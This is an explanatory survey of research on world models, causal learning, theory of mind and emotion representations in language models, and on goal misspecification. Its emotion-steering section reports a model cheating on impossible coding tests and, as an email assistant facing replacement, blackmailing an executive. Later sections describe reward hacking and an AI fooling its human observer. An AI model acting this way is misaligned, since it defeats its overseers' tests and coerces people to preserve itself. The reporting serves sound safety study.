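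One model's score for the state of objects returning to view fell from 0.66 to 0.62 when its size increased from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. The models had more trouble with objects that should have changed in place than with objects that should have moved. In *MemoBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with different videos, including real recordings of processes such as pouring powder. None of the ten models they tested reliably remembered objects that had left view.

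Researchers disagree about why generated worlds don't persist when the camera turns away. *Persistent Computational State* (2026) argues that for an important class of models the fault lies outside the model, and proposes changing the software that runs it. The experiments with hidden balls suggest that training matters as well. A video model is normally trained to get the visible picture right, so an object outside the frame affects its training only if it comes back before the clip ends. For *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 1.5 million training examples in which hidden objects matter, and a model they fine-tuned on these did better than the others in its category.

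## What can be learned by acting that cannot be learned from records?

A record shows what happened, but not what would have happened if someone had acted differently. This limit matters most when the people in the record had reasons for their actions, as doctors do when they decide whom to treat.

### Seeing a treatment and giving one

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients with the same disease, half of them severe cases. Its doctors gave a drug to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

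| Cases | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 68 (68%) |

Patients in both groups recovered more often with the drug. Yet treated patients did worse overall, because most were severely ill before treatment. A model trained on records that leave out severity would correctly predict a 50 percent chance of recovery for a treated patient and 68 percent for an untreated one. A doctor who based treatment on these predictions would withhold a drug that works. If doctors treated everyone, 65 percent of patients would recover, compared with 50 percent if they treated no one.

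The notation $do(\text{treated})$ means that someone gives the drug regardless of how ill the patient is:

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{treated}) = 0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.50$$

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{treated})) = 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.65$$

Severe cases make up 80 percent of the patients whom doctors chose to treat, but only 50 percent of all patients.

Records that include severity therefore give the answer only to someone who knows what caused the severity. Suppose instead that the drug itself makes the disease severe in 80 percent of those who take it, while only 20 percent of other patients become severe. The table would be the same, but now treating everyone would lower recovery from 68 to 50 percent. More records of this kind would never distinguish the two cases, but a trial in which a coin flip decides who gets the drug would. Cooper and Velasquez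 (2026) make the general point in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* that if two things tend to occur together, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both.

Records also cannot show the results of actions that nobody took. If the doctors had treated all 100 severe cases, no calculation from the records could produce the 20 percent figure for severe cases without the drug.

### Text also reports experiments

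A language model's training text includes reports of clinical trials that explain who got the drug and why, so the model doesn't have to learn medicine from bare counts. The text also includes forum threads in which programmers change one line of code and report what happened. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive learning from learning by observation alone. Someone who reads a trial report is learning passively, but from an experiment.

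Researchers tested whether a passive learner can learn how to experiment. They built small systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links each time. An expert program set each variable in turn, watched the others, and then chose the best way to raise a target variable. A network learned only to predict the expert's actions. In its training data, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, the network acted for itself in systems where D had the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the new link and used it, with results close to the best possible. Its choices were closer to the best possible ones than to those predicted by rules based on correlations. Observing the new system without experimenting on it wasn't enough.

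Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a text-trained model with 70 billion parameters and no post-training. In each game, described in words, an object's color, shape or texture determined whether it earned a reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which property mattered. The prompt contained four sample games in which only two of these properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the third mattered, but only if the samples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers had selected samples that worked well on the two familiar properties, and the model chose its actions from a short list.

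A model can learn from text how to experiment and what reported experiments found. For a new system, it still has to run the experiment or find someone who has. Asking a language model to imagine the result doesn't replace this step. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) identifies causal links by asking a model whether one variable would change if someone set the value of another. The paper calls these questions interventions, but nothing outside the model changes, so the answers add no new evidence about the system.

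### Causal parrots

Another objection is that repeating causal facts found in text doesn't show causal understanding. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) give the example of altitude and temperature in *Causal Parrots*. One could infer from measurements in many cities that higher altitude causes lower temperatures, but a language model can skip the inference because Wikipedia states the conclusion. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data. They accept that this would be extremely difficult to prove, since it would require tracing the answers back to the data.

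The paper's own tests don't fit the conjecture well. These included questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45 percent right, which is worse than always answering yes. GPT-4 got all of them right, though an earlier version of the test was public and may have been in its training data. It also answered all six questions about causal chains between made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. It can't have read causal facts about these. It could have learned the general pattern from text, but applying it to new cases is more than reciting facts. The objection is stronger as a claim about where the knowledge comes from, since people did the original experiments and a model that only reads about them inherits the experiments' mistakes and gaps.

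### What a capable agent must contain

Two theorems by Google DeepMind researchers address whether an agent could succeed in a wide range of situations without a model of its world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has to make good decisions after conditions change. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To judge without trial and error which patients are at risk, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

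Let $\sigma$ be a change in conditions that the agent knows about, $\pi_\sigma$ the agent's way of deciding under that change, and $U$ the value of the result. The agent is robust if its expected result is always within $\delta$ of the best possible:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

Richens and Everitt proved that the agent's decisions then determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects $U$. The model becomes exact as $\delta$ goes to zero. One can extract it by gradually varying the mixture of conditions and noting where the agent's decision switches.

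The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with every change to any single variable and with any mixture of such changes. The best decision must depend on the conditions. The agent's decision must also not affect the environment, so the theorem covers diagnosing a patient but not treating one, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction. The theorem also has rare exceptions, where the numbers cancel out exactly.

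*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do change their environment. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. An agent is offered a choice between two goals for the next 100 presses, that the door open more than $k$ times or that it open at most $k$ times. A competent agent picks "more than" when $k$ is small and "at most" when $k$ is large. If it switches at about $k = 70$, the probability is about 0.7, so an observer can estimate the probability from the agent's choices without pressing the button.

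In general, let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate extracted from the agent. If the agent can pursue goals of up to $n$ successive steps, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.7$, $n = 101$ and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.065. If the agent succeeds half as often as a perfect one, the limit rises only to 0.092. Agents that pursue long goals must therefore contain accurate models even if they often fail. But Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent cares only about the immediate result, even perfect choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

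The proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. Real agents fail completely at some goals, and the proof guarantees nothing about agents that do. But in a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average.

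Neither theorem requires the agent to have learned by acting. If a language model trained only on text met the conditions, it would also have to contain such a model, and the text must have held enough information to learn it. The theorems don't establish that an agent uses the model to plan. They do confirm that some records are insufficient. Training on the hospital's table alone could not produce an agent that decides correctly both when severity leads to treatment and when treatment leads to severity.

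### Language models as simulators

The text simulators in Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, are a more practical test of what models can learn from records of actions. The researchers trained language models to take the place of an environment. An agent writes an action, such as opening a drawer, and the simulator writes what happens next. The training data were mostly records of GPT-4o acting in the real environments, which are themselves text programs. Accuracy here is the share of responses that match the real environment's exactly:

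| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

Consistency measures whether errors build up over a whole task. An agent works through the task in the fine-tuned simulator, and software replays its actions in the real environment. The score is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. The shopping simulator scored lowest because it had to invent search results. When it started from real results, GPT-4o's consistency rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

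The simulators also did worse with weaker agents. Weak agents often take pointless actions, but GPT-4o seldom does, so its records contain little about the results of such actions. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared a simulator trained on 4,000 records of GPT-4o with one trained on 1,000 records from each of four agents. With the mixed records, consistency for GPT-4o-mini, which was in neither set, rose from 0.49 to 0.81, though these figures rest on few successes because the agent rarely succeeded. The average for four agents outside the training data rose from 0.83 to 0.91, while the average for the four agents in the mixed data fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79. Variety helped mainly with unfamiliar behavior, much as random games and routes made the Othello and taxi networks more coherent.

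### Sutton, LeCun and the continuum

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks imitating human text is the wrong starting point. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also holds that learning needs a goal, because without one no action is better than another. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, and Sutton wants machines to do this for as long as they operate.

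Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2022 that predicting tokens can't produce the structured representations that planning needs, according to Dubois's summary in *From Tokens to States* (2026). LeCun proposed networks that instead predict an abstract representation of the next state, given an action. V-JEPA 2, the video model that lost track of hidden balls, belongs to this family. It learns mostly from recorded video, so LeCun's proposal doesn't meet Sutton's demand for experience.

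Dubois argues that language models and world models lie on a continuum. A world model has states, actions and a rule for how actions change states. In a language model, the state is the text so far, the only action is to add a token, and the new state is the longer text. One can change the training task step by step, from predicting one token to predicting several tokens, to a summary of the later text, to the network's own next internal state, and finally to the next state of an environment after an action.

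The formal part of this argument proves little. Adding a token to a text always gives the longer text, so by this definition even a model that produces nonsense is a world model. The list of training tasks is more useful because it shows where the practical difficulty lies. According to Dubois, every task except the last can use ordinary text, of which there are about 10 trillion tokens. The last needs records that pair actions with their results, and there are only about a billion samples of those. The text simulators weaken LeCun's objection because they predict the results of actions well, one token at a time. But their environments consist of text, so the description leaves out nothing important.

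### Robots, and action without a body

In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind took models trained on text and images from the web and trained them further to control a robot arm. In unfamiliar situations the robot succeeded in 62 percent of trials, compared with 32 percent for an earlier system without the training on web data. It could follow instructions about objects that appeared only in the web data. But that data gave it no physical skills beyond those in the robot recordings it was also trained on.

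Language models also did poorly at planning for a robot when other software handled its movements. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs had language models direct a robot vacuum cleaner through household errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95 percent. These models are now more than a year old, so the gap may have narrowed. LeCun's approach also needed a little robot data. Meta reported in 2025 that V-JEPA 2 could plan how to pick up and place objects in new laboratories after training on more than a million hours of ordinary video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings.

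These results support Sutton and LeCun's views on movement, because text and video leave out much of what a robot needs. They are also evidence against learning from scratch, because the systems needed much less robot data when they could draw on knowledge from records. None of these robots learned from its own successes and failures, so the results don't test Sutton's main claim.

Reinforcement learning in post-training comes closer to learning by acting, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts, and it needs no body. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) describes a model with 14 billion parameters that practiced on 3,500 causal questions much like the one about the drug. After a short introduction with worked solutions, it received a reward only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy on a separate test rose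 from 27 to 93.5 percent. A version trained only to imitate worked solutions scored 70 percent, and OpenAI's o3 scored 55 percent. However, every question stated which variables cause which, so the model learned to calculate effects from a known causal structure, not to discover one.

Cooper and Velasquez trained a small language model to choose experiments on a simulated system. The model chose which variables to set, and training favored the choices that taught a second program most about how the system works. With five variables, the second program's median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 when a standard statistical method chose the experiments. The language model learned to concentrate on the direct causes of variables with several causes, a strategy supported by causal theory. Here too the researchers supplied the causal links, and at each step they tried four candidate experiments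 in the simulation to find the best, which would be expensive in a laboratory.

Sutton's criticism therefore applies better to pretraining than to finished models, which have experienced the consequences of their actions and been given something like a goal. Most of them still stop learning when training ends, and their experience covers only environments that can return a result automatically. The reward can also be a flawed goal, since a model can learn to score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) instead rewards a model for predicting what an action will lead to. In a customer-service test, the trained model considered several possible customer replies before predicting one, which requires some idea of what the customer wants.

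## What do language models represent about people's beliefs and emotions?

Knowing whether a customer is angry makes it easier to predict what they will write next. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of research on the company's model Claude, uses this example to explain why a network trained on human writing might come to represent emotions. Similarly, a character who feels guilty makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. The same reasoning applies to beliefs and desires. Like the weather in the umbrella diary, they are among the hidden causes of most writing, so a network that infers them from earlier text can better predict later text.

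This is a reason to expect such representations, but it isn't evidence that they exist, because a network could rely on shortcuts here, as it could with the diary.

### Where will Sally look?

Psychologists have a standard test of whether children understand that other people can be wrong. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is rather than where Sally believes it is. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people.

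The original false-belief story appears in many texts, so Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new tasks of this kind. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 passed many false-belief tasks but failed slightly altered versions. In one classic task, for example, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn.

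In 2025, Sclar and colleagues made a harder test by generating stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects, and keeping those that models often got wrong. GPT-4o answered 9 percent of these correctly and Llama-3.1-70B none, according to Sahin, Webb and Frankland's *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026). These scores are close to the worst case, and adults also fail some altered versions of the standard tasks.

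In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models with public parameters on 192 short passages in which an object is moved. A character sees the move in half of the passages and misses it in the other half, so always choosing the old location would score 50 percent. The models averaged 56.4 percent and the best reached 74.5 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for people. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The largest models had about 32 billion, so these results are a poor guide to the leading commercial models.

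Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, examined when the ability appears in two of the same model families. They found that performance rose above chance relatively late in pretraining, and only in models that were large enough. Post-training helped most with passages in which a character has a false belief that the text never mentions.

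Models that write out their reasoning before they answer, such as GPT-5, do better on altered stories. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new tasks based on Ullman's changes because his examples might be in the training data. They attribute the improvement to the models finding the correct answer more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. GPT-3.5's failures are therefore weak evidence about current models, although correct answers still don't show how a model finds them.

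### How a model looks up what Bob believes

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces in detail how models compute what a character believes. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the prompt's rules, people have beliefs only about what they did or saw. Bob therefore believes that the bottle contains beer, and the correct answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown".

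While a model processes the story, it has no information about which question will follow. It labels things by their order of appearance, so that Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. These labels are patterns in the activations, and they don't depend on the particular names. The model later uses them in two steps, called lookbacks because attention goes back from a later token to an earlier one:

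1. The binding lookback finds the label of the right drink. During the story, the model copies the labels "first character" and "first object" to the activations at the word "beer". When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies the same two labels to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches the two copies and retrieves another label stored at "beer", which is "first drink".
2. The answer lookback uses the label "first drink" to find the word that carries it, and retrieves the word "beer".

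A library works in much the same way. You look up a book's shelf number in the catalog, then go to the shelf to get it.

To test these steps, the researchers copied activations from one story into another, using 80 pairs of stories for each experiment. For the answer lookback, the question in one story was about Carla's cup, and the answer was "coffee", the second drink. In the other story, Carla came first and filled her cup with tea, so the answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied them after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea", because the activations there already contained the word. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, so the copied activations must have carried the label "first drink" rather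 than a word.

To test the binding lookback, the researchers used a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order and copied only its activations at the drinks. Each drink remained the same word but received the other position's labels. When asked the same question about Carla's cup, the model now answered "beer" instead of "coffee", most reliably when the activations were copied in layers 33 to 38.

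In a further experiment, the researchers swapped the labels at the characters and objects. This changed the answer only when they held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, both copies of each label changed together and still matched.

Some stories add a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should now have a belief about the cup. The model appears to give this sentence its own label and copy the label to the tokens that follow. A third step, the visibility lookback, matches the copies and retrieves information about Carla. This is probably her label as the second character, though the experiments have not confirmed this.

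To test this, the researchers started with a story in which Bob can't see Carla and copied in activations from one in which he can. Copying them at the sentence about visibility in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to "coffee". Copying them at the question and answer tokens had the same effect after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, the answer changed only when they made both edits, as one would expect if two copies of a label have to match.

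As with the swap of Texas for California, damage to the network is unlikely to explain such specific changes in the answers.

The account covers few models and very simple stories. Prakash and colleagues worked mainly with the post-trained version of Llama-3-70B and found the same pattern in post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They chose these models because most of the others they tried couldn't do the task reliably. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, answered 43 percent of the stories with visibility statements correctly before post-training and 91 percent afterward. They analyzed only stories that the model had answered correctly. None of the three models consistently handled visibility statements in stories with three characters. Experiments on BigToM, a collection of more varied stories, gave preliminary signs of the same steps, but the model stored the labels in different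 parts of its activations.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

A false belief resembles any other out-of-date record. Suppose Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Her belief about its location is now false, just as a photograph taken before the move is out of date. Similarly, in Python, a change to the list `a` after `b = a.copy()` leaves `b` with the old values, whereas after `b = a` both change.

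Sahin and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-14B uses the same parts of its network for all three cases. They measured the effect of each attention head, a unit that fetches information from earlier tokens. Heads in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether a belief had diverged from the facts, and mostly different heads in later layers fetched the answer. Across heads, the effects for diverging beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and at 0.87 with those for code.

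The researchers then applied edits computed from one kind of prompt to another. On belief stories, an edit computed from photographs moved the answer slightly more than one computed from beliefs, and an edit computed from code moved it about three quarters as much. Edits transferred less well in other directions. On photograph prompts, for instance, the edit from code had 23 percent of the effect of the edit from photographs.

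In people, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which many researchers take as evidence that the brain has specialized mechanisms for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialization in the model, but their experiments can't rule it out. They used only three story templates and repeated some of the analyses in one other model, Gemma-2-27B.

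This makes the false-belief task a narrower test than its reputation suggests. A model that passes may still be poor at working out what Alice wants, or why she lied to the owner. It's no reason to dismiss the models' answers, though, because keeping an outdated record separate from the current facts is a sensible way to predict where Alice will drive.

### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotions are harder to test than beliefs because no simple rule determines what an angry person will do. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with a list of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. The model then processed the stories, and the researchers averaged its activations from the 50th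 token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{a}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{a}_{e'}$$

The researchers subtracted the average over all emotions, which removes what the stories have in common. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to more than emotion words. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers. The "surprised" vector became active when a user asked about an attached contract but had attached nothing.

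These vectors apply to whoever the text is currently about, whether that is the user, a fictional character or the assistant. If a story mentions a calm friend and later refers to her with the pronoun "her", the vector for calm becomes active again in later layers. Sofroniew and colleagues found no activation that continuously represents one character's mood, and suggest that the model retrieves the mood from earlier tokens when needed. This would resemble the way Llama-3-70B retrieves Bob's beliefs, though nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same.

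To test whether the vectors affect behavior, the researchers steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a vector to its activations or subtracting it. They first had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, such as formatting data or helping someone defraud elderly people, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 212 points corresponds to winning about 77 percent of comparisons.

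They also gave the model programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. One task required a function that adds up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The numbers in the tests were evenly spaced, so the model could pass by writing a function that checked a few of them and applied a formula. Writing such a function is reward hacking, because it would pass the tests but give wrong sums for other lists. Across seven such tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 percent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 percent with strong steering toward it. The rate fell from about 65 percent with strong steering away from "calm" to about 10 percent with strong steering toward it.

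In another test, the model played an email assistant called Alex. Company emails revealed that Alex would soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The table shows how often the model blackmailed him, and how often it cheated on the adding task, with moderate steering:

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
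| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model. The final version recognized the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone in it, and Anthropic reports that the released model rarely behaves this way.

Opposite edits had opposite effects, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain these results. Not every unpleasant emotion increases blackmail, since steering toward "sad" reduced it, as did steering toward "happy". Steering toward anger increased blackmail at low strength, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

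The experiments don't show that these vectors are the main cause of blackmail in an unsteered model, and Sofroniew and colleagues assume that many other representations contribute. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behavior modeled on how people act under the influence of an emotion, and state that their results do not imply subjective experience.

### How much comes from word associations

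The prompt for the emotion stories banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms so that the vectors would capture the emotion rather than its name. Barenholtz doubted that this was enough. A story about a desperate man might still mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left him, and these words often occur near "desperate" in other texts.

He tested this with static word embeddings, the same method that had recovered much of the geography in place names. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same prompt and a smaller model. He averaged the vectors of each story's words, computed a direction for each emotion from stories on some of the topics, and used these directions to classify stories on the other topics. This method identified the right emotion 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with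 8.3 percent for guessing. Even directions computed only from the vectors of the 12 emotion words identified the right emotion 28 to 33 percent of the time.

This weakens the decoding evidence because the embeddings don't process the story. If they can identify the emotion on new topics, doing the same with Claude's activations doesn't show that Claude represents anything beyond the words' usual associations. Prohibiting the stories from naming the emotion doesn't help, since the embeddings can identify it without the name too. In a collection of Reddit comments, removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym barely changed how well the embeddings could separate 27 emotions.

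Barenholtz found something similar for pain. A 2026 study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the activations of 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from other sentences. Given one sentence of each kind, static embeddings scored the one about pain higher 85 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 percent for the language models. The embeddings distinguished pain from intense positive experiences only 66 to 71 percent of the time, while the models did so in every case. The models therefore have an advantage, but word associations are enough to produce much of the published separation.

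The steering results are a different kind of evidence. Static embeddings can show that information is available in a story's words, but they can't explain why changing a model's activations makes it cheat. Barenholtz says explicitly that his comparison can't address steering. It can't address the Tylenol prompts either, because averaging word vectors can't capture how one number changes the meaning of everything around it.

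Steering does not establish what a vector represents. The "desperate" vector might encode a concept of desperation, or a cluster of associated words that makes the model continue as texts about desperate people do. When steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat on the adding task, its written reasoning showed no sign of emotion, which is evidence against a purely verbal effect.

### Where simulated people differ from real ones

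Everything a text-trained model learns about people comes from what somebody wrote. People who write little appear mostly in other people's descriptions, and thoughts nobody found worth recording don't appear at all. The emotion vectors reflect people even less directly, because they come from stories that Claude wrote. Their two main dimensions of variation correlate with people's ratings of 45 emotions, at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. But this agreement doesn't show that desperate people would resort to blackmail as often as the steered model did.

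Models can also pick up habits of expression that people share. Someone who writes "John thinks the book is in the box" often implies that John is wrong. Trott and colleagues found that models favored the false belief more after "thinks" than after a sentence about where John looks. They then found the same bias in the answers of 613 people, and its size was within the range seen across the models. Testing models can therefore suggest something about people that researchers hadn't thought to check.

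The models predicted the rest of people's answers less well. People got about 17 percent of the passages wrong, so an accurate simulation would have to make mistakes on the same passages. The best model's probabilities explained only 26 percent of the variation in people's answers between passages. Some of the mismatch is noise, because there were only 613 answers for 192 passages, or about three each. But whether the character had seen the object move also affected people's answers more than any model's.

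Models also differ from people on tasks with no set question to answer, such as the free associations to abstract nouns. In the word game Decrypto, players must give clues that their teammates will understand and their opponents won't. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models played this game worse than both people and simple programs that use word embeddings.

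## Does understanding what people want make a model pursue it?

A model that can work out what Alice wants has some of what it needs to help her. But it could use the same information to flatter her, or to give her work that only looks like what she asked for. Whether it helps depends on whether it represents her intention, can carry it out, and is disposed to do so.

Researchers have to test separately whether a model understands what people want, whether it can do it, and whether it is disposed to do it. In the adding task on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cheated, they could test understanding by asking the model what the function is for, and ability by setting a time limit that a real solution can meet. They can test disposition only when doing what the programmer wants would not earn the highest score, as in the original task. The helpful response there was to report that no real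 solution could pass the tests, but a model that understood this could still write a fake one.

### Goals that earn the same reward

In goal misspecification, training rewards something other than what the designers want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a simulated boat that sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race. Misspecification also occurs in language models. In April 2026 OpenAI explained that its models kept mentioning goblins because a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures.

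In goal misgeneralization, a model keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. The reward is correct, but the unintended goal earned just as much of it during training. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a 2022 study, the trained network still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

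A little arithmetic shows why training couldn't prevent this. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and lies somewhere else in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training levels. A network that heads for the end touches a moved coin by accident with probability $p$. If both kinds of network always get past the obstacles, the average advantage of going for the coin is

$$\bar{R}_{\text{coin}} - \bar{R}_{\text{end}} = 10\,\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

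When $\varepsilon = 0$, the advantage is zero no matter how long training lasts, so the network's inductive bias determines which goal it learns. When the coin is moved in 2 percent of levels and $p = 0.5$, the advantage is 0.1 points per level, which is only 1 percent of the reward but always favors the coin.

The network could have represented everything in the level accurately, including the coin's position, and still run to the end.

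An assistant that aims to do what the user intends earns the same reward as one that aims to do what the rater will approve, until a rater misjudges an answer. The reward is then misspecified. Rogero mentions a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but fooled the human observer by hovering in front of it.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

The debate about AI and human values began with stories about wishes. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a machine that brings about whatever future its user specifies. The user's mother is in a burning building, so the user wishes for her to be farther from its center, and the machine throws her out of the building. If the user adds a button for regretted wishes and tells the machine to avoid any future in which someone presses it, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

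Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" argues that intelligence isn't enough to make an AI pursue what people value. A superintelligent AI would understand what its makers had meant, but it would act on the goal they had given it. They couldn't fix this by telling it to do what they meant, because that instruction would also have to become part of its goal.

Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that also published Rogero's survey. In a 2017 talk, Soares separated an AI's objective from the process that picks actions to achieve it. In the usual notation of decision theory, the system chooses

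$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $U(o)$ is the value that the system's objective gives to that outcome. Learning about people improves $P$. If $U$ counts passed tests, a better understanding of the programmer only helps the system find better ways to pass them.

MIRI's 2017 research agenda compares this with human evolution. People can learn that natural selection favored sexual pleasure because it led to reproduction and still not object to contraception.

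The argument assumes that one of $P$ and $U$ can improve while the other stays the same. It also assumes that a system is unlikely to acquire human values by chance, because they are so complicated that most possible goals differ from them in some important way.

### Does a model that can judge outcomes solve part of the problem?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett accepts that understanding values differs from caring about them. But he thinks MIRI's researchers had described two hard problems: specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person does, and getting an AI to maximize that function.

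Soares's talk used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom to illustrate the first problem. The broom keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, because its instructions leave out the other things Mickey cares about. Barnett points out that GPT-4 generally does what a user means in such cases, and can say in plain words whether a flooded room is a good outcome. That matters to his argument because people can use the model's knowledge only if the model expresses it. He concludes that the first problem was easier than MIRI expected, and that its researchers should become more optimistic about alignment. He says explicitly that he is not claiming GPT-4 cares about human values.

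Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. Barnett answered that he had never attributed that view to him. He argued that a superintelligence's understanding would come too late to help anyone specify its goals, while GPT-4's came early enough to be useful. MIRI's side conceded that it hadn't expected such good language abilities so soon, but denied that the lack of them had ever been a major part of the difficulty.

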